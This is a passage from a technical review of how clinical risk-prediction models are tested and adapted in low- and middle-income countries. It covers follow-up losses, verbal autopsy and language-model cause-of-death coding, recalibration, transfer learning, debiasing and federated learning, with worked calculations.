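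Dividing each apparent O/E by the share of deaths recorded would correct the error, but only if the researcher knew that share for each group. A national completeness figure is not enough, because applying the overall 40% to everyone would give an O/E of 1.5 in the city and 0.5 in the villages, and the correct model would seem wrong in both. Some hospitals have no outcome data at all, which is why the study of covid-19 models in nine LMICs had to leave out Ghana.

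### Finding patients after they go home

Many hospital models predict death from any cause, so researchers need to know only whether each patient is alive. The most direct method is to contact every patient or family. *Validation of a risk-prediction model for pediatric post-discharge mortality after hospital admission* (Hooft, Umuhoza and colleagues, 2025) tested five Ugandan models this way in Rwanda. The models predict whether a child treated for an infection will die within six months of leaving hospital. Staff phoned families two, four and six months after discharge, and visited those who had no phone or did not answer. They completed follow-up for 1,123 of the 1,161 children who had left hospital alive (96.7%) and found that 58 had died.

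Hospitals in different countries can also use the same follow-up plan. *Morbidity and unplanned healthcare encounters after hospital discharge among young children* reports 60-day outcomes for 4,243 of 4,391 children discharged from one referral hospital in Tanzania and one in Liberia.

Phone calls alone may reach far fewer people. *Comparing Two Frailty Tools for the Prediction of Mortality in Older People* (Davidson, Murray and colleagues, 2026) followed 308 patients aged 60 or over from four hospitals in northern Tanzania. About a year after admission, researchers called up to three numbers for each patient, up to three times each. They learned what had happened to 194 patients (63%), of whom 100 had died. The death rate among all 308 was between 32.5%, if all the missing patients were alive, and 69.5%, if all were dead. If a model had predicted 154 deaths, its ratio of observed to expected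 deaths (O/E) would be between 0.65 and 1.39, so this follow-up could not show whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk.

The same limits apply to any study. If *D* patients are known to have died, *L* are lost and the model predicted *E* deaths, then:

*D*/*E* ≤ true O/E ≤ (*D* + *L*)/*E*

In Rwanda, 58 children were known to have died (*D*) and 38 were lost to follow-up (*L*). If a model predicted 58 deaths, the true O/E could be between 1.0 and 1.66. The upper limit is very unlikely, because all 38 lost children would have to be dead. But it shows why a follow-up rate means little without the death rate, because losing 3% of patients matters when only 5% die.

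Losing patients to follow-up biases the measured death rate if the dead are harder to trace than the living. Davidson and colleagues found no sign that the patients they lost were older or frailer than the rest, but they could not compare how many had died. *Accuracy of the Wound Healing Questionnaire in the diagnosis of surgical-site infection* reports that researchers reached 90.3% of 1,196 surgical patients by phone, but the odds of reaching a patient with a confirmed wound infection were less than half those for other patients. Contact is probably even harder when the patient has died.

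Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and staff reach 95% of the survivors but the families of only 60% of the dead. Although overall follow-up is high, at 91.5%, only 60 of the 915 patients traced have died, or 6.6%, so a model that correctly predicted 10% mortality has an apparent O/E of 0.66. Staff could correct this without tracing all 85 missing patients. If they traced a random 30, they would expect to find about 14 deaths, which implies about 40 among the 85.

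Some researchers infer deaths instead. *Heart Failure Care and Post-Hospital Outcomes in Northwestern Tanzania* describes a registry whose staff called each patient on three different days, then asked insurers about those they could not reach. If an unreachable patient was uninsured, two researchers read the medical records and chose between "likely dead" and "unknown". A phone number that no longer works is some evidence of death in Tanzania, where numbers lapse after three months without use and are tied to mobile banking. But the researchers also considered vital signs and the severity of the heart failure. If a model used the same information, testing it against these guesses would be partly circular. A validation study should therefore report results with and without them.

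The cost per patient can be modest. In Malawi, a national phone survey about deaths cost $17.40 per completed interview, according to *Interactive voice response surveys as a method for increasing the representativeness*. At that price, 900 interviews would cost about $16,000. A hospital that already has its patients' phone numbers might pay less, but home visits would add travel and staff time. Villagers were also hard to reach in the Malawian survey. Only about a third of people who answered an automated screening call lived in a rural area, though most Malawians do.

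### Counting every death in a few places

Field staff at health and demographic surveillance sites, which also supply data to GBD, follow everyone in a small area. A hospital that could match its patients to a site's list of residents would learn about deaths at home without tracing each family. But the fieldwork has to continue for years, and the matching misses patients who live outside the area. The sites also record few deaths. *A comparison of verbal autopsy assignment methods to obtain adult cause-specific mortality* had 1,564 records of adult deaths from two Ugandan sites for 2013 to 2021, about 170 a year.

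Sample registration applies the same idea to areas spread across a country. In Mozambique, the COMSA programme records deaths in 700 clusters of about 300 households each. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues used its records of 1,192 newborns and 2,812 older children under five who died between 2018 and 2023 in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (2026). Sierra Leone set up a similar system because families and officials reported only 25% of deaths through the ordinary system, according to *Child, maternal, and adult mortality in Sierra Leone* (2022).

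A good national sample can give developers a death rate based on counted deaths, which they could use instead of a modelled burden estimate to set a model's average risk. It is much less useful for testing individual predictions, because it would include few of the patients being followed. Sierra Leone's sample covers about 5% of homes, so of 1,000 patients discharged from a hospital there, only about 50 would live in a sampled home. At 10% mortality, about five of those 50 would die.

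### From an interview to a cause of death

Heart-risk scores predict deaths from particular causes, so testing them requires knowing what each person died of. Where no doctor saw the patient, the usual way to find the cause is verbal autopsy. An interviewer asks a relative a fixed list of questions, such as whether the person had a fever and for how long, and usually also writes down the relative's own account of the illness.

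The quality of the interview limits how accurately a cause of death can be assigned. *Get in the Picture* found that only 16% of countries and territories in Asia and the Pacific regularly trained interviewers. To recognise that a baby died from lack of oxygen at birth, for example, the interviewer must ask how soon the baby cried. Among newborns who had died of complications during birth, Pramanik and colleagues found no answer to this question for 7 of 20 in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa.

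Doctors or software then choose the cause of death. In Sierra Leone, two doctors independently read each interview and initially agreed on a broad cause for only 6,942 of 11,920 deaths (58%), according to *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025).

Three computer methods are widely used:

- InterVA starts from experts' estimates of how often each symptom occurs with each cause, and combines them using Bayes' rule.
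- InSilicoVA keeps the experts' ranking of those probabilities but estimates their values from the interviews, along with each cause's share of deaths.
- Tariff gives each symptom a number of points for each cause, based on deaths with known causes, and adds up the points. *Estimating causes of community death of adults in Myanmar* describes its use in a nationwide sample, where the software chose from 33 adult causes.

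A simplified example with two causes shows how InterVA combines symptoms. Suppose fast breathing occurs in 40% of malaria deaths and 90% of pneumonia deaths, and convulsions occur in 40% of malaria deaths and 10% of pneumonia deaths. A child who died had both symptoms. If the symptoms occur independently within each disease, the probability of having both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for malaria and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for pneumonia. Where the two diseases kill equally often, the probability that the child died of malaria is 0.16/0.25, or 64%. Where pneumonia kills four times as many children as malaria, the probability of malaria falls to 31%. As with the dengue models, the probability depends on how common each disease is locally.

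### How often the assigned cause is right

To measure accuracy, researchers need deaths whose causes they already know. The most widely used set comes from hospitals at six sites in Mexico, Tanzania, India and the Philippines, where laboratory tests, tissue samples or scans had established the cause. Interviewers who did not know the cause then questioned the families.

The hardest and most relevant test is to train a method at five sites and apply it to the sixth. In *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (2021), InSilicoVA assigned the correct cause, out of 34, to between 23% and 33% of adult deaths, depending on the site. No newer statistical method in the comparison exceeded 47% at any site.

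The shares of deaths from each cause can be much more accurate than this, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Cause-fraction accuracy measures how close the estimated shares are to the true ones:

Accuracy = 1 − (sum of absolute errors in the shares) / [2 × (1 − smallest true share)]

Suppose three diseases cause 50%, 30% and 20% of deaths, and verbal autopsy gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The absolute errors add up to 0.2. The largest possible total is 1.6, which would result from assigning every death to the rarest disease, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.2/1.6, or 0.875. Ignoring the interviews and giving each disease a third of the deaths would score 0.79, so a score of 0.6 in this example would be worse than an equal split.

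*Probabilistic Cause-of-death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (2014), which introduced InSilicoVA, shows how much accuracy depends on having local reference deaths:

| Method | Trained on the same site | Trained on the five other sites |
|---|---|---|
| InSilicoVA | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| InterVA | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Tariff | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The reference deaths all happened in hospital, so these scores may not apply to people who died at home, whose relatives may know less about the illness.

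### Tissue samples and language models

A stricter reference comes from the Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS), which investigates stillbirths and deaths of children under five. Staff take small needle samples from the brain, lungs and liver, and test for more than 125 pathogens. A panel of specialists then decides the cause of death. According to *Deaths with preceding hospitalisations within 180 days in eight countries*, staff must learn of the death within 24 hours, or 72 hours if the body was refrigerated. *Introducing Minimally Invasive Tissue Sampling to Ascertain Cause of Death in Children* reports established sites in nine countries, each needing working pathology, microbiology and molecular laboratories. Few countries could afford this for every death. Only about 12% to 13% of the sampled deaths occurred outside health facilities.

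Researchers have recently tested whether large language models, which can read the relative's own account, assign causes better than the older methods. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the interviews from the six-site reference set. Wen and colleagues compared it with doctors in Sierra Leone. In *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model*, Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier GPT-4o with tissue sampling in six African countries. For the last two studies, the table shows agreement on individual deaths on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

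| Study | Deaths | Reference cause | Individual deaths | Cause-fraction accuracy | Same measure, older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 | 7,580 adults | Hospital tests | 48.6% right | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-5 | 6,939, all ages | Two doctors who agreed | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Carshon-Marsh and colleagues, GPT-4o | 862 children | Tissue sampling | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.07–0.08 |

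The language models did better than the older methods in all three studies, but the scores depend heavily on the reference used. The doctors in Sierra Leone had only the interviews to go on, so a model could agree with them and still have the wrong cause. Wen and colleagues also excluded the 42% of deaths on which the doctors initially disagreed, which were probably the hardest to classify. When tissue sampling was the reference, GPT-4o identified 60 of 130 malaria deaths (46%), compared with 30% for InSilicoVA and 23% for InterVA. Only 37% of the deaths that GPT-4o attributed to malaria were due to malaria.

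That last comparison is not entirely fair to either side. CHAMPS did not supply the families' own accounts, so the researchers built artificial ones from the questionnaire. These lacked much of the information that language models use best. The researchers also added positive test results for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, which may have helped GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right for 49% of deaths with short accounts and 63% of those with the longest.

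GPT-5's accuracy also varied by cause of death. It identified more than 90% of maternal deaths among the reference adults but often confused heart attacks with strokes. That confusion would make it a poor way to check the separate heart disease and stroke predictions behind the WHO charts, but would matter less for a score that combines them.

Wen and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5 at about $0.05 per 100 records, far less than the fieldwork. But the models sometimes gave different answers for the same record, and the researchers had to send families' accounts to an outside company's servers.

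### Correcting the totals

If researchers know how often verbal autopsy makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the share of deaths due to a cause. Suppose it assigns 50% of deaths to heart disease, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Then:

True share = (assigned share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 deaths.

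| True cause | Assigned to heart disease | Assigned to another cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Another cause | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A model that had correctly predicted 400 heart deaths would have an O/E of 1.25 before the correction and 1.0 after it. The correction works even though verbal autopsy gave 260 of the 1,000 people the wrong cause.

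Those 260 errors still matter for testing how well a model ranks individual patients. The corrected total is 400, but nobody knows which 180 of the 500 supposed heart deaths had another cause. If a model perfectly separated the 400 people who would die of heart disease from the other 600, its AUC would be 1 against the true causes but 0.74 against the verbal autopsy results. A researcher could easily reject an excellent model because of mistakes in the outcome data.

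Real data also show that methods can agree on totals but disagree on individual deaths. *Evaluating the performance of verbal autopsy* (Marston, 2025) examined 2,378 adult deaths in East Africa and found that doctors and software attributed similar shares of deaths to broad causes. But they disagreed on more than 30% of individual deaths at age 50 and over, the ages at which most heart deaths occur. The totals sometimes differed too. At one of the two Ugandan surveillance sites, the share of men's deaths attributed to infections other than HIV and tuberculosis was 24% using InSilicoVA software, 15% using doctors' assessments and 11% using InterVA software.

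With many causes, researchers replace the two error rates with a table of how often the software misclassifies each cause as each of the others. Pramanik and colleagues estimated such tables from CHAMPS deaths and applied them to Mozambique's sample registration data. Three computer methods together had attributed 26% of newborn deaths to infections such as sepsis and meningitis. Correction raised that share to 58% (95% interval 47% to 68%), because the software had misclassified many of these infections as prematurity or complications during birth.

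A correction that more than doubles a figure depends heavily on the error rates used to calculate it. Those rates come mostly from children who died in hospitals, whereas the Mozambican programme records deaths in the community. The rates also vary between countries; one method recognised 31% of newborn infections in Kenya but only 6% in South Africa. Pramanik and colleagues allow for such differences but acknowledge that nobody can verify the rates for deaths without a reference cause.

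In the heart disease example, if the false-positive rate were really 20% instead of 30%, the true share would be 50%, not 40%. The correction becomes even less stable when sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate. If sensitivity is 40% and the false-positive rate is 30%, a two-point error in the assigned share becomes a 20-point error in the corrected share.

CHAMPS covers only children under five, so researchers who want to correct counts of adult heart deaths would have to use error rates from other sources, such as the six-site reference set, which dates from 2007 to 2010. For now, the safest way to test a hospital model for adults is against death from any cause, which a family can report without a diagnosis.

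### How many patients a test needs

Even with complete follow-up, a small study gives an imprecise answer. Collins and colleagues warn that many validation studies are too small. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to estimate the O/E with a chosen precision:

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × SE²)

Here *p* is the share of patients expected to die, and SE is the standard error of the natural logarithm of the O/E. With 10% mortality and an SE of 0.1, *n* is 0.9/(0.1 × 0.01), or 900. If the O/E is 1, its 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 1.22. With 2% mortality, the same precision requires 4,900 patients, because precision depends mainly on the number of deaths. The formula accounts only for chance variation, so a larger study does not make up for deaths missing from the data.

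The next table gives the interval around an O/E of 1 for groups of different sizes, all with 10% mortality.

| Patients in the group | Expected deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 18 | 0.65–1.55 |
| 450 | 45 | 0.76–1.32 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.82–1.22 |
| 3,600 | 360 | 0.91–1.10 |

A study of 900 patients can therefore check the overall average reasonably well but not each group within it. If 20% of the patients are villagers, there are only 180 of them, and the model could predict a third too few deaths among them without the study clearly showing it. To estimate the villagers' O/E as precisely as the overall one, researchers would need 900 villagers, so they would have to enroll 4,500 patients in the usual proportions or recruit a larger share of villagers. Comparing the model's error between villagers and city patients takes still more patients. Estimating the ratio of the two O/Es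 with an SE of 0.1 would require 1,800 in each group.

In the Rwandan study, Hooft and colleagues expected 8% of the children to die after discharge, but only about 5% did. The models were well calibrated for predicted risks below 10%, but there were too few deaths to check higher predictions, which matter most for deciding which children need extra care. *Post-discharge mortality in suspected pediatric sepsis* reports that 37 of the 58 deaths were among children from the hospital in Kigali, the capital, where 10.3% died after discharge, and 21 were among those from the hospital in rural Ruhengeri, where 2.7% did. With only 21 deaths at Ruhengeri, the 95% interval for a model's ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) would have run from about 0.66 to 1.52 even if its average prediction had been exactly right.

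## Which ways of adapting or retraining a model narrow the gap?

A hospital with records of its patients' outcomes can use them to adapt a model as well as to test it. It can change a single number, such as the decision threshold, or train a new model. Estimating more numbers from local patients can correct more kinds of error, but chance distorts every estimate when there are few patients.

### Changing the decision threshold

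At Hospital B, every patient's real risk is twice what the pneumonia score predicts. To monitor everyone with a real risk of 15% or more, the hospital can keep the score and lower its threshold to a predicted risk of 7.5%. Patients with one point, whose predicted risk is 8%, then get monitoring. The predicted risks are still wrong, so doctors should not quote them to families.

Changing the threshold cannot improve how well a model ranks patients, so catching more of those who will die usually means more false alarms. Choosing the threshold can also require data from many patients. A hospital that wants to catch 85% of deaths has to measure sensitivity among the patients who died, and the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 100 deaths and about 22 points with 10.

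### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks themselves. If *p* is the original risk and *p′* the corrected one, the usual formula is:

logit(*p′*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

The logit of a risk is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Changing *a* multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A value of *b* below 1 shrinks the differences between patients, which corrects a model that exaggerates them. The simplest version keeps *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*. Kigo and colleagues did this for Smart Triage in Kenya. Their update divided every child's odds by 4.5, which is the same as setting *a* to −1.5.

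*Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* (Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of *a* = −1.049 and *b* = 0.781 for the 4C Mortality Score, a British covid-19 model. The researchers had data on 7,973 patients from seven Colombian emergency departments and used a national register to find deaths after discharge. Within 30 days, 901 patients had died, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.57.

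For a patient with a predicted risk of 40%, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, and the logit is −0.405. The corrected logit is −1.049 + 0.781 × (−0.405) = −1.366. This corresponds to odds of 0.255 and a risk of 20%.

| Original predicted risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10.6% |
| 40% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 32.5% |

The researchers suggest admitting patients with a risk of 4% or more. A patient whose original predicted risk was 5% would qualify before the correction but not after it.

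The recalibrated score had an O/E and a calibration slope of 1.00. These perfect results were inevitable because the researchers tested the correction on the same patients they had used to calculate it. Testing it on later patients would be more informative, especially since the original score overestimated risk more after hospitals began using corticosteroids.

Valderrama-Beltrán and colleagues also report that the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.73. Recalibration cannot have caused this increase, because when *b* is positive the formula keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* notes this for the same method.

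A single recalibration for all patients also cannot remove errors that cancel out across groups. In the earlier example of Hospital A, the O/E was 1.7 for villagers and 0.7 for city patients, but 1.0 overall, so changing *a* for everyone would not help. A separate *a* for each group would help if the hospital recorded where patients lived and had enough deaths in each group. If the hospital's records miss deaths at home, recalibration will make the predictions match the incomplete records.

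A correction calculated in one country may not suit another. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* estimated that the calibration slope of Berzuini's covid-19 model could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.25 in a new LMIC, where 1 is ideal.

### When recalibration helps and when it does harm

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested recalibration on samples of 100 and 500 local patients. In stroke trial data, 80% of patients in the original population died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% in the new one. Recalibrating on 500 patients from the new population cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 20–22 percentage points to about 2. In sepsis data, where the outcome rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, the gap fell from 12–14 points to about 3. Recalibrating on 100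 patients helped less.

Simulations in the same study showed that recalibrating a model that is already nearly right can make it worse. Recalibrating on 100 patients increased one model's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even with 500 patients, recalibration made predictions slightly worse when the model had been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population. Recalibration adds its own chance error, so it helps only when the model's original error is larger than the error it adds.

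Hospitals could go further and re-estimate the weight of every predictor. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* advises considering this when a model ranks patients poorly, but notes that simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that re-estimating the weights never beat recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* describes a compromise called closed testing, which re-estimates all the weights only if there is enough evidence that they differ in the new population.

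*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues against adjusting a model before finding out why it is wrong. In one example, a hospital recalibrates a cancer model because its pathologists grade tumours differently from those where the model was built. But the hospital is about to adopt the grading used there, and the original model would then be the better choice.

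Hospital B could make a similar mistake by doubling the predicted risks if its patients die because oxygen runs out. The new predictions would be accurate only until the supply improves, and they could distract managers from fixing the shortage. But finding the cause may take months, and a model that predicts half the real risk can harm patients in the meantime. The hospital could correct the predictions now, investigate the cause, and recalculate the correction if care changes.

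### Transfer learning and local training

Transfer learning takes a model trained elsewhere and continues its training on data from local patients. It changes the predictor weights, so it can improve ranking as well as calibration.

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested British models that detect covid-19 from 14 vital signs and blood tests taken on arrival. They trained the models on 701 patients with covid-19 in Oxford and on controls from before the pandemic. At four UK hospital groups, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82. The AUC of their neural network was only 0.577 at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 at the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi, both close to chance. In Ho Chi Minh City, it flagged 91% of patients with covid-19 but also 86% of those without it.

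The researchers then continued the network's training on the earliest 20% of patients at one Vietnamese hospital (about 364 people in Ho Chi Minh City or 322 in Hanoi). They chose a threshold on the next 20% and tested the model on the last 60%. They also tested each adapted model on the other hospital's patients. For comparison, they trained new networks on the same local patients without British data.

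| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| UK model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| UK model adapted in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| UK model adapted in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

Data from a few hundred local patients accounted for most of the improvement. In Ho Chi Minh City, transfer learning from the British data raised the AUC by 0.130, and training on local data alone raised it by 0.087. The British data therefore added 0.043, which is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). In Hanoi, the model trained only on local data did slightly better than the adapted one, but the difference could be due to chance.

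Even after transfer learning, the models correctly ruled out covid-19 in only about 33% to 42% of patients who did not have it. An AUC of 0.7 is clearly better than 0.58 but still modest.

The two Vietnamese hospitals do not routinely test for some of the British predictors, such as albumin and C-reactive protein, at admission. The researchers filled these gaps with synthetic values by blending the results of similar British patients. This raised the AUC of the adapted models by 1% to 3%, which could easily be due to chance. The benefit was likely to be small because a synthetic result is calculated from measurements the model already has, so it cannot replace a real blood test on that patient.

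Training a model on local patients avoids dependence on foreign data, but it takes many patients to estimate risks reliably. Ebrahim's simulations tested a form of logistic regression and three neural networks pretrained on simulated data. When developed on 3,000 patients from the target population, the regression and two of the networks were well calibrated in 63% to 83% of samples if the outcome affected 10% or 30% of patients, but in only 35% to 50% if it affected 3%. The third network did worse.

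### What the Vietnamese results can show about countries

The UK and Vietnamese hospitals differed in much more than national income. The UK patients came through emergency departments, and 4% to 12% had covid-19. The Vietnamese patients came from intensive-care units in hospitals for infectious diseases, and 75% of those in Ho Chi Minh City and 65% of those in Hanoi had covid-19.

Higher prevalence alone would not lower the AUC, but the patients without covid-19 were also different. In Vietnam, they typically had another infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which is much harder to distinguish from covid-19 than a broken leg is. The British model might have failed just as badly in a British intensive-care unit for infectious diseases. Testing it there would have helped separate the effect of the country from the effect of the patient mix.

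Errors in the recorded measurements may also have contributed. The lowest haemoglobin in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, which Yang and colleagues suspect was a unit conversion error. They kept such values to test how the models performed on real data.

The study therefore gives good evidence that data from a few hundred local patients can improve a badly matched model, but much weaker evidence about how poorly British models perform in Vietnam in general.

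### Joint training and debiasing

A developer can also train one model on patients from several countries. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, combined data from the same four UK hospital groups and the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. The Vietnamese hospital supplied 1,092 of the 42,385 training patients, or 2.6%.

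Most of the Vietnamese hospital's patients had covid-19, so they made up roughly 28% of the covid-19 cases in the training data. A model could therefore gain accuracy by treating any peculiarity of that hospital's records as a sign of covid-19. Temperature and respiratory rate differed most from the British data. The hospital used non-digital thermometers under the arm, and its busy staff may not always have counted breaths carefully.

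The researchers tried two debiasing methods, which change how a model learns in order to reduce differences between groups. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, had already tested both on British patients.

In adversarial debiasing, one network predicts covid-19 while a second, the adversary, learns to identify the patient's hospital from the first network's output. Training penalises the first network when the adversary succeeds, which pushes it towards predictions that reveal less about the hospital.

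Reinforcement learning trains a network to classify patients by giving it a positive reward for each correct classification and a negative one for each error. The debiasing version adjusts the rewards to reduce differences between hospitals.

The researchers measured equalized odds by the standard deviation of the true-positive and false-positive rates across the five sites, so zero would mean identical rates at every site. In the table, "Vietnam" means the test patients from Ho Chi Minh City. XGBoost is a common method that combines many decision trees.

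| Model | Spread of true-positive rates | Spread of false-positive rates | Sensitivity, all sites | Specificity, all sites | Sensitivity, Vietnam | Specificity, Vietnam | AUC, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.086 | 0.264 | 80.1% | 78.8% | 98.9% | 15.9% | 0.836 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.075 | 0.246 | 81.1% | 76.1% | 97.1% | 17.0% | 0.723 |
| Network without respiratory rate | 0.052 | 0.196 | 81.9% | 67.4% | 93.1% | 20.5% | 0.694 |
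| Adversarial debiasing | 0.074 | 0.227 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 93.8% | 22.7% | 0.757 |
| Reinforcement-learning debiasing | 0.056 | 0.204 | 82.9% | 71.6% | 94.2% | 23.9% | 0.781 |

Compared with the ordinary network, reinforcement learning reduced both spreads and improved the AUC in Vietnam. Adversarial debiasing changed the spreads much less. Removing respiratory rate, the most informative predictor, reduced the spreads about as much as reinforcement learning did but lowered the AUC.

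The benefit to Vietnamese patients was small. The published percentages imply that 276 of the Vietnamese test patients had covid-19 and 88 did not. The reinforcement-learning model correctly ruled out covid-19 in 21 of the 88, while the ordinary network did so in 15, but it missed 16 of the 276 cases and the ordinary network missed 8.

The gap narrowed partly because the model got worse in Britain. Specificity across all sites fell by 4.5 percentage points, and nearly all the patients without covid-19 were British, so about 1,400 more British patients got false positives. That increase accounts for about two-fifths of the narrowing in false-positive rates.

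XGBoost had the worst equalized odds but the best AUC in Vietnam, meaning it ranked Vietnamese patients well. The researchers had chosen a single threshold using mostly British data, so a separate threshold for Vietnam might have helped more than debiasing. If scores followed bell curves of equal width in patients with and without covid-19, an AUC of 0.836 would allow a specificity of about 40% at the 94% sensitivity that reinforcement learning reached. The study did not test a separate threshold, though Yang and colleagues suggest setting one for each site.

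### Should such different hospitals have equal error rates?

Suppose a model achieved perfect equalized odds, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75% in both countries. The same error rates would have very different consequences:

| Per 1,000 patients | UK hospital, 8% with covid-19 | Vietnamese hospital, 75% with covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with covid-19 whom the model clears | 8 | 75 |
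| Patients without covid-19 whom it clears | 690 | 188 |
| Share of cleared patients who have covid-19 | 1% | 29% |

A British doctor could reasonably move a cleared patient to an open ward, but a Vietnamese doctor who did the same would often expose other patients to the virus. The Vietnamese hospital needs higher sensitivity, even if that means more false alarms, so equal error rates are the wrong target for these two hospitals.

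Checking for equalized odds can still reveal a problem. False-positive rates of 76% to 84% in Ho Chi Minh City made the models nearly useless for choosing whom to isolate, and an average over all sites would have hidden this. The sensible response is to reduce errors at that hospital, because making the model less accurate in Britain would improve the fairness score without helping anyone in Vietnam. Equal rates are a better goal for hospitals that see similar patients and use the model for the same decision.

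### Federated learning

Laws and hospital policies often prevent researchers from pooling patients' records. Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the records. Typically, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages the weights in proportion to each hospital's number of patients and sends the average back for another round.

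Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, tested three types of model on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Compared with training at a single hospital, federated training raised the AUC by an average of 0.060 for neural networks, 0.053 for random forests (which combine many decision trees) and only 0.002 for logistic regression. The large gains may therefore reflect how poorly complex models perform when trained only on a small hospital's data.

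The clearest gains came at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the smallest, with 86 patients, the random forest raised the AUC by 0.368, but the 95% interval was 0.09 to 0.63 because the test used only about 17 patients. Gains shrank at hospitals with more than 1,000 patients, and at one hospital the federated neural network lowered the AUC by 0.088. The study did not measure calibration, so it does not show whether the predicted risks were accurate.

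*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used data on 22,234 people starting HIV treatment in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. The researchers simulated a federation by keeping each site's data separate during training. The table gives average AUCs for the best federated method, which included a final stage of training on each site's own patients.

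| Outcome | Each site alone | Federated, then adapted locally | Best model with pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Death within 3 years | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Tuberculosis within 1 year | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| AIDS-related cancer within 1 year | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.779 |

Federated models performed almost as well as models trained on pooled records, but both were only slightly better than local models. The two Honduran sites, with 382 and 283 patients, gained more than average, while Haiti, with 13,456, gained almost nothing. Haiti had enough patients to train its own model, and its epidemic differs from those in the other countries. When the researchers created artificial sites with increasingly different patients, federated models got worse, and for cancer they eventually did worse than local ones.

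In *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction*, Kovor and Osei (2026) simulated a federation of five Ghanaian regions, using survey data on 10,287 young children. Malaria prevalence ranged from 2.9% to 30.1%, but these differences reduced performance by only about 2%.

Simulating federated learning on one computer avoids the practical difficulties of running it across hospitals. *Surviving the Edge* (2026) identifies unreliable networks as a major obstacle to federated learning in African settings. The Brazilian random forest may suit these settings better than a neural network, because each hospital sends its decision trees to the server only once.

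Like pooled training, federated learning may produce a joint model that fits a small hospital's patients badly if they differ from the rest. A hospital with 86 of 17,022 patients contributes only about 0.5% of the average. Ploddi and colleagues describe a related experiment in which combining models from five health databases improved the ranking of patients in an unseen database, but calibration was still poor. A hospital that receives a joint model will therefore probably need to recalibrate it. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* compared ways of adding data from other populations and found that adjusting only *a* gave generally consistent results.

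### What 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records allow

The table gives the 95% interval for the measured O/E of a perfectly calibrated model in a hypothetical hospital where 10% of patients die, the records capture every death, and 20% of patients are villagers.

| Local records | Deaths | O/E, all patients | O/E, villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.56–1.80 | 0.27–3.72 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.83–1.20 | 0.66–1.52 |
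| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.94–1.06 | 0.88–1.14 |

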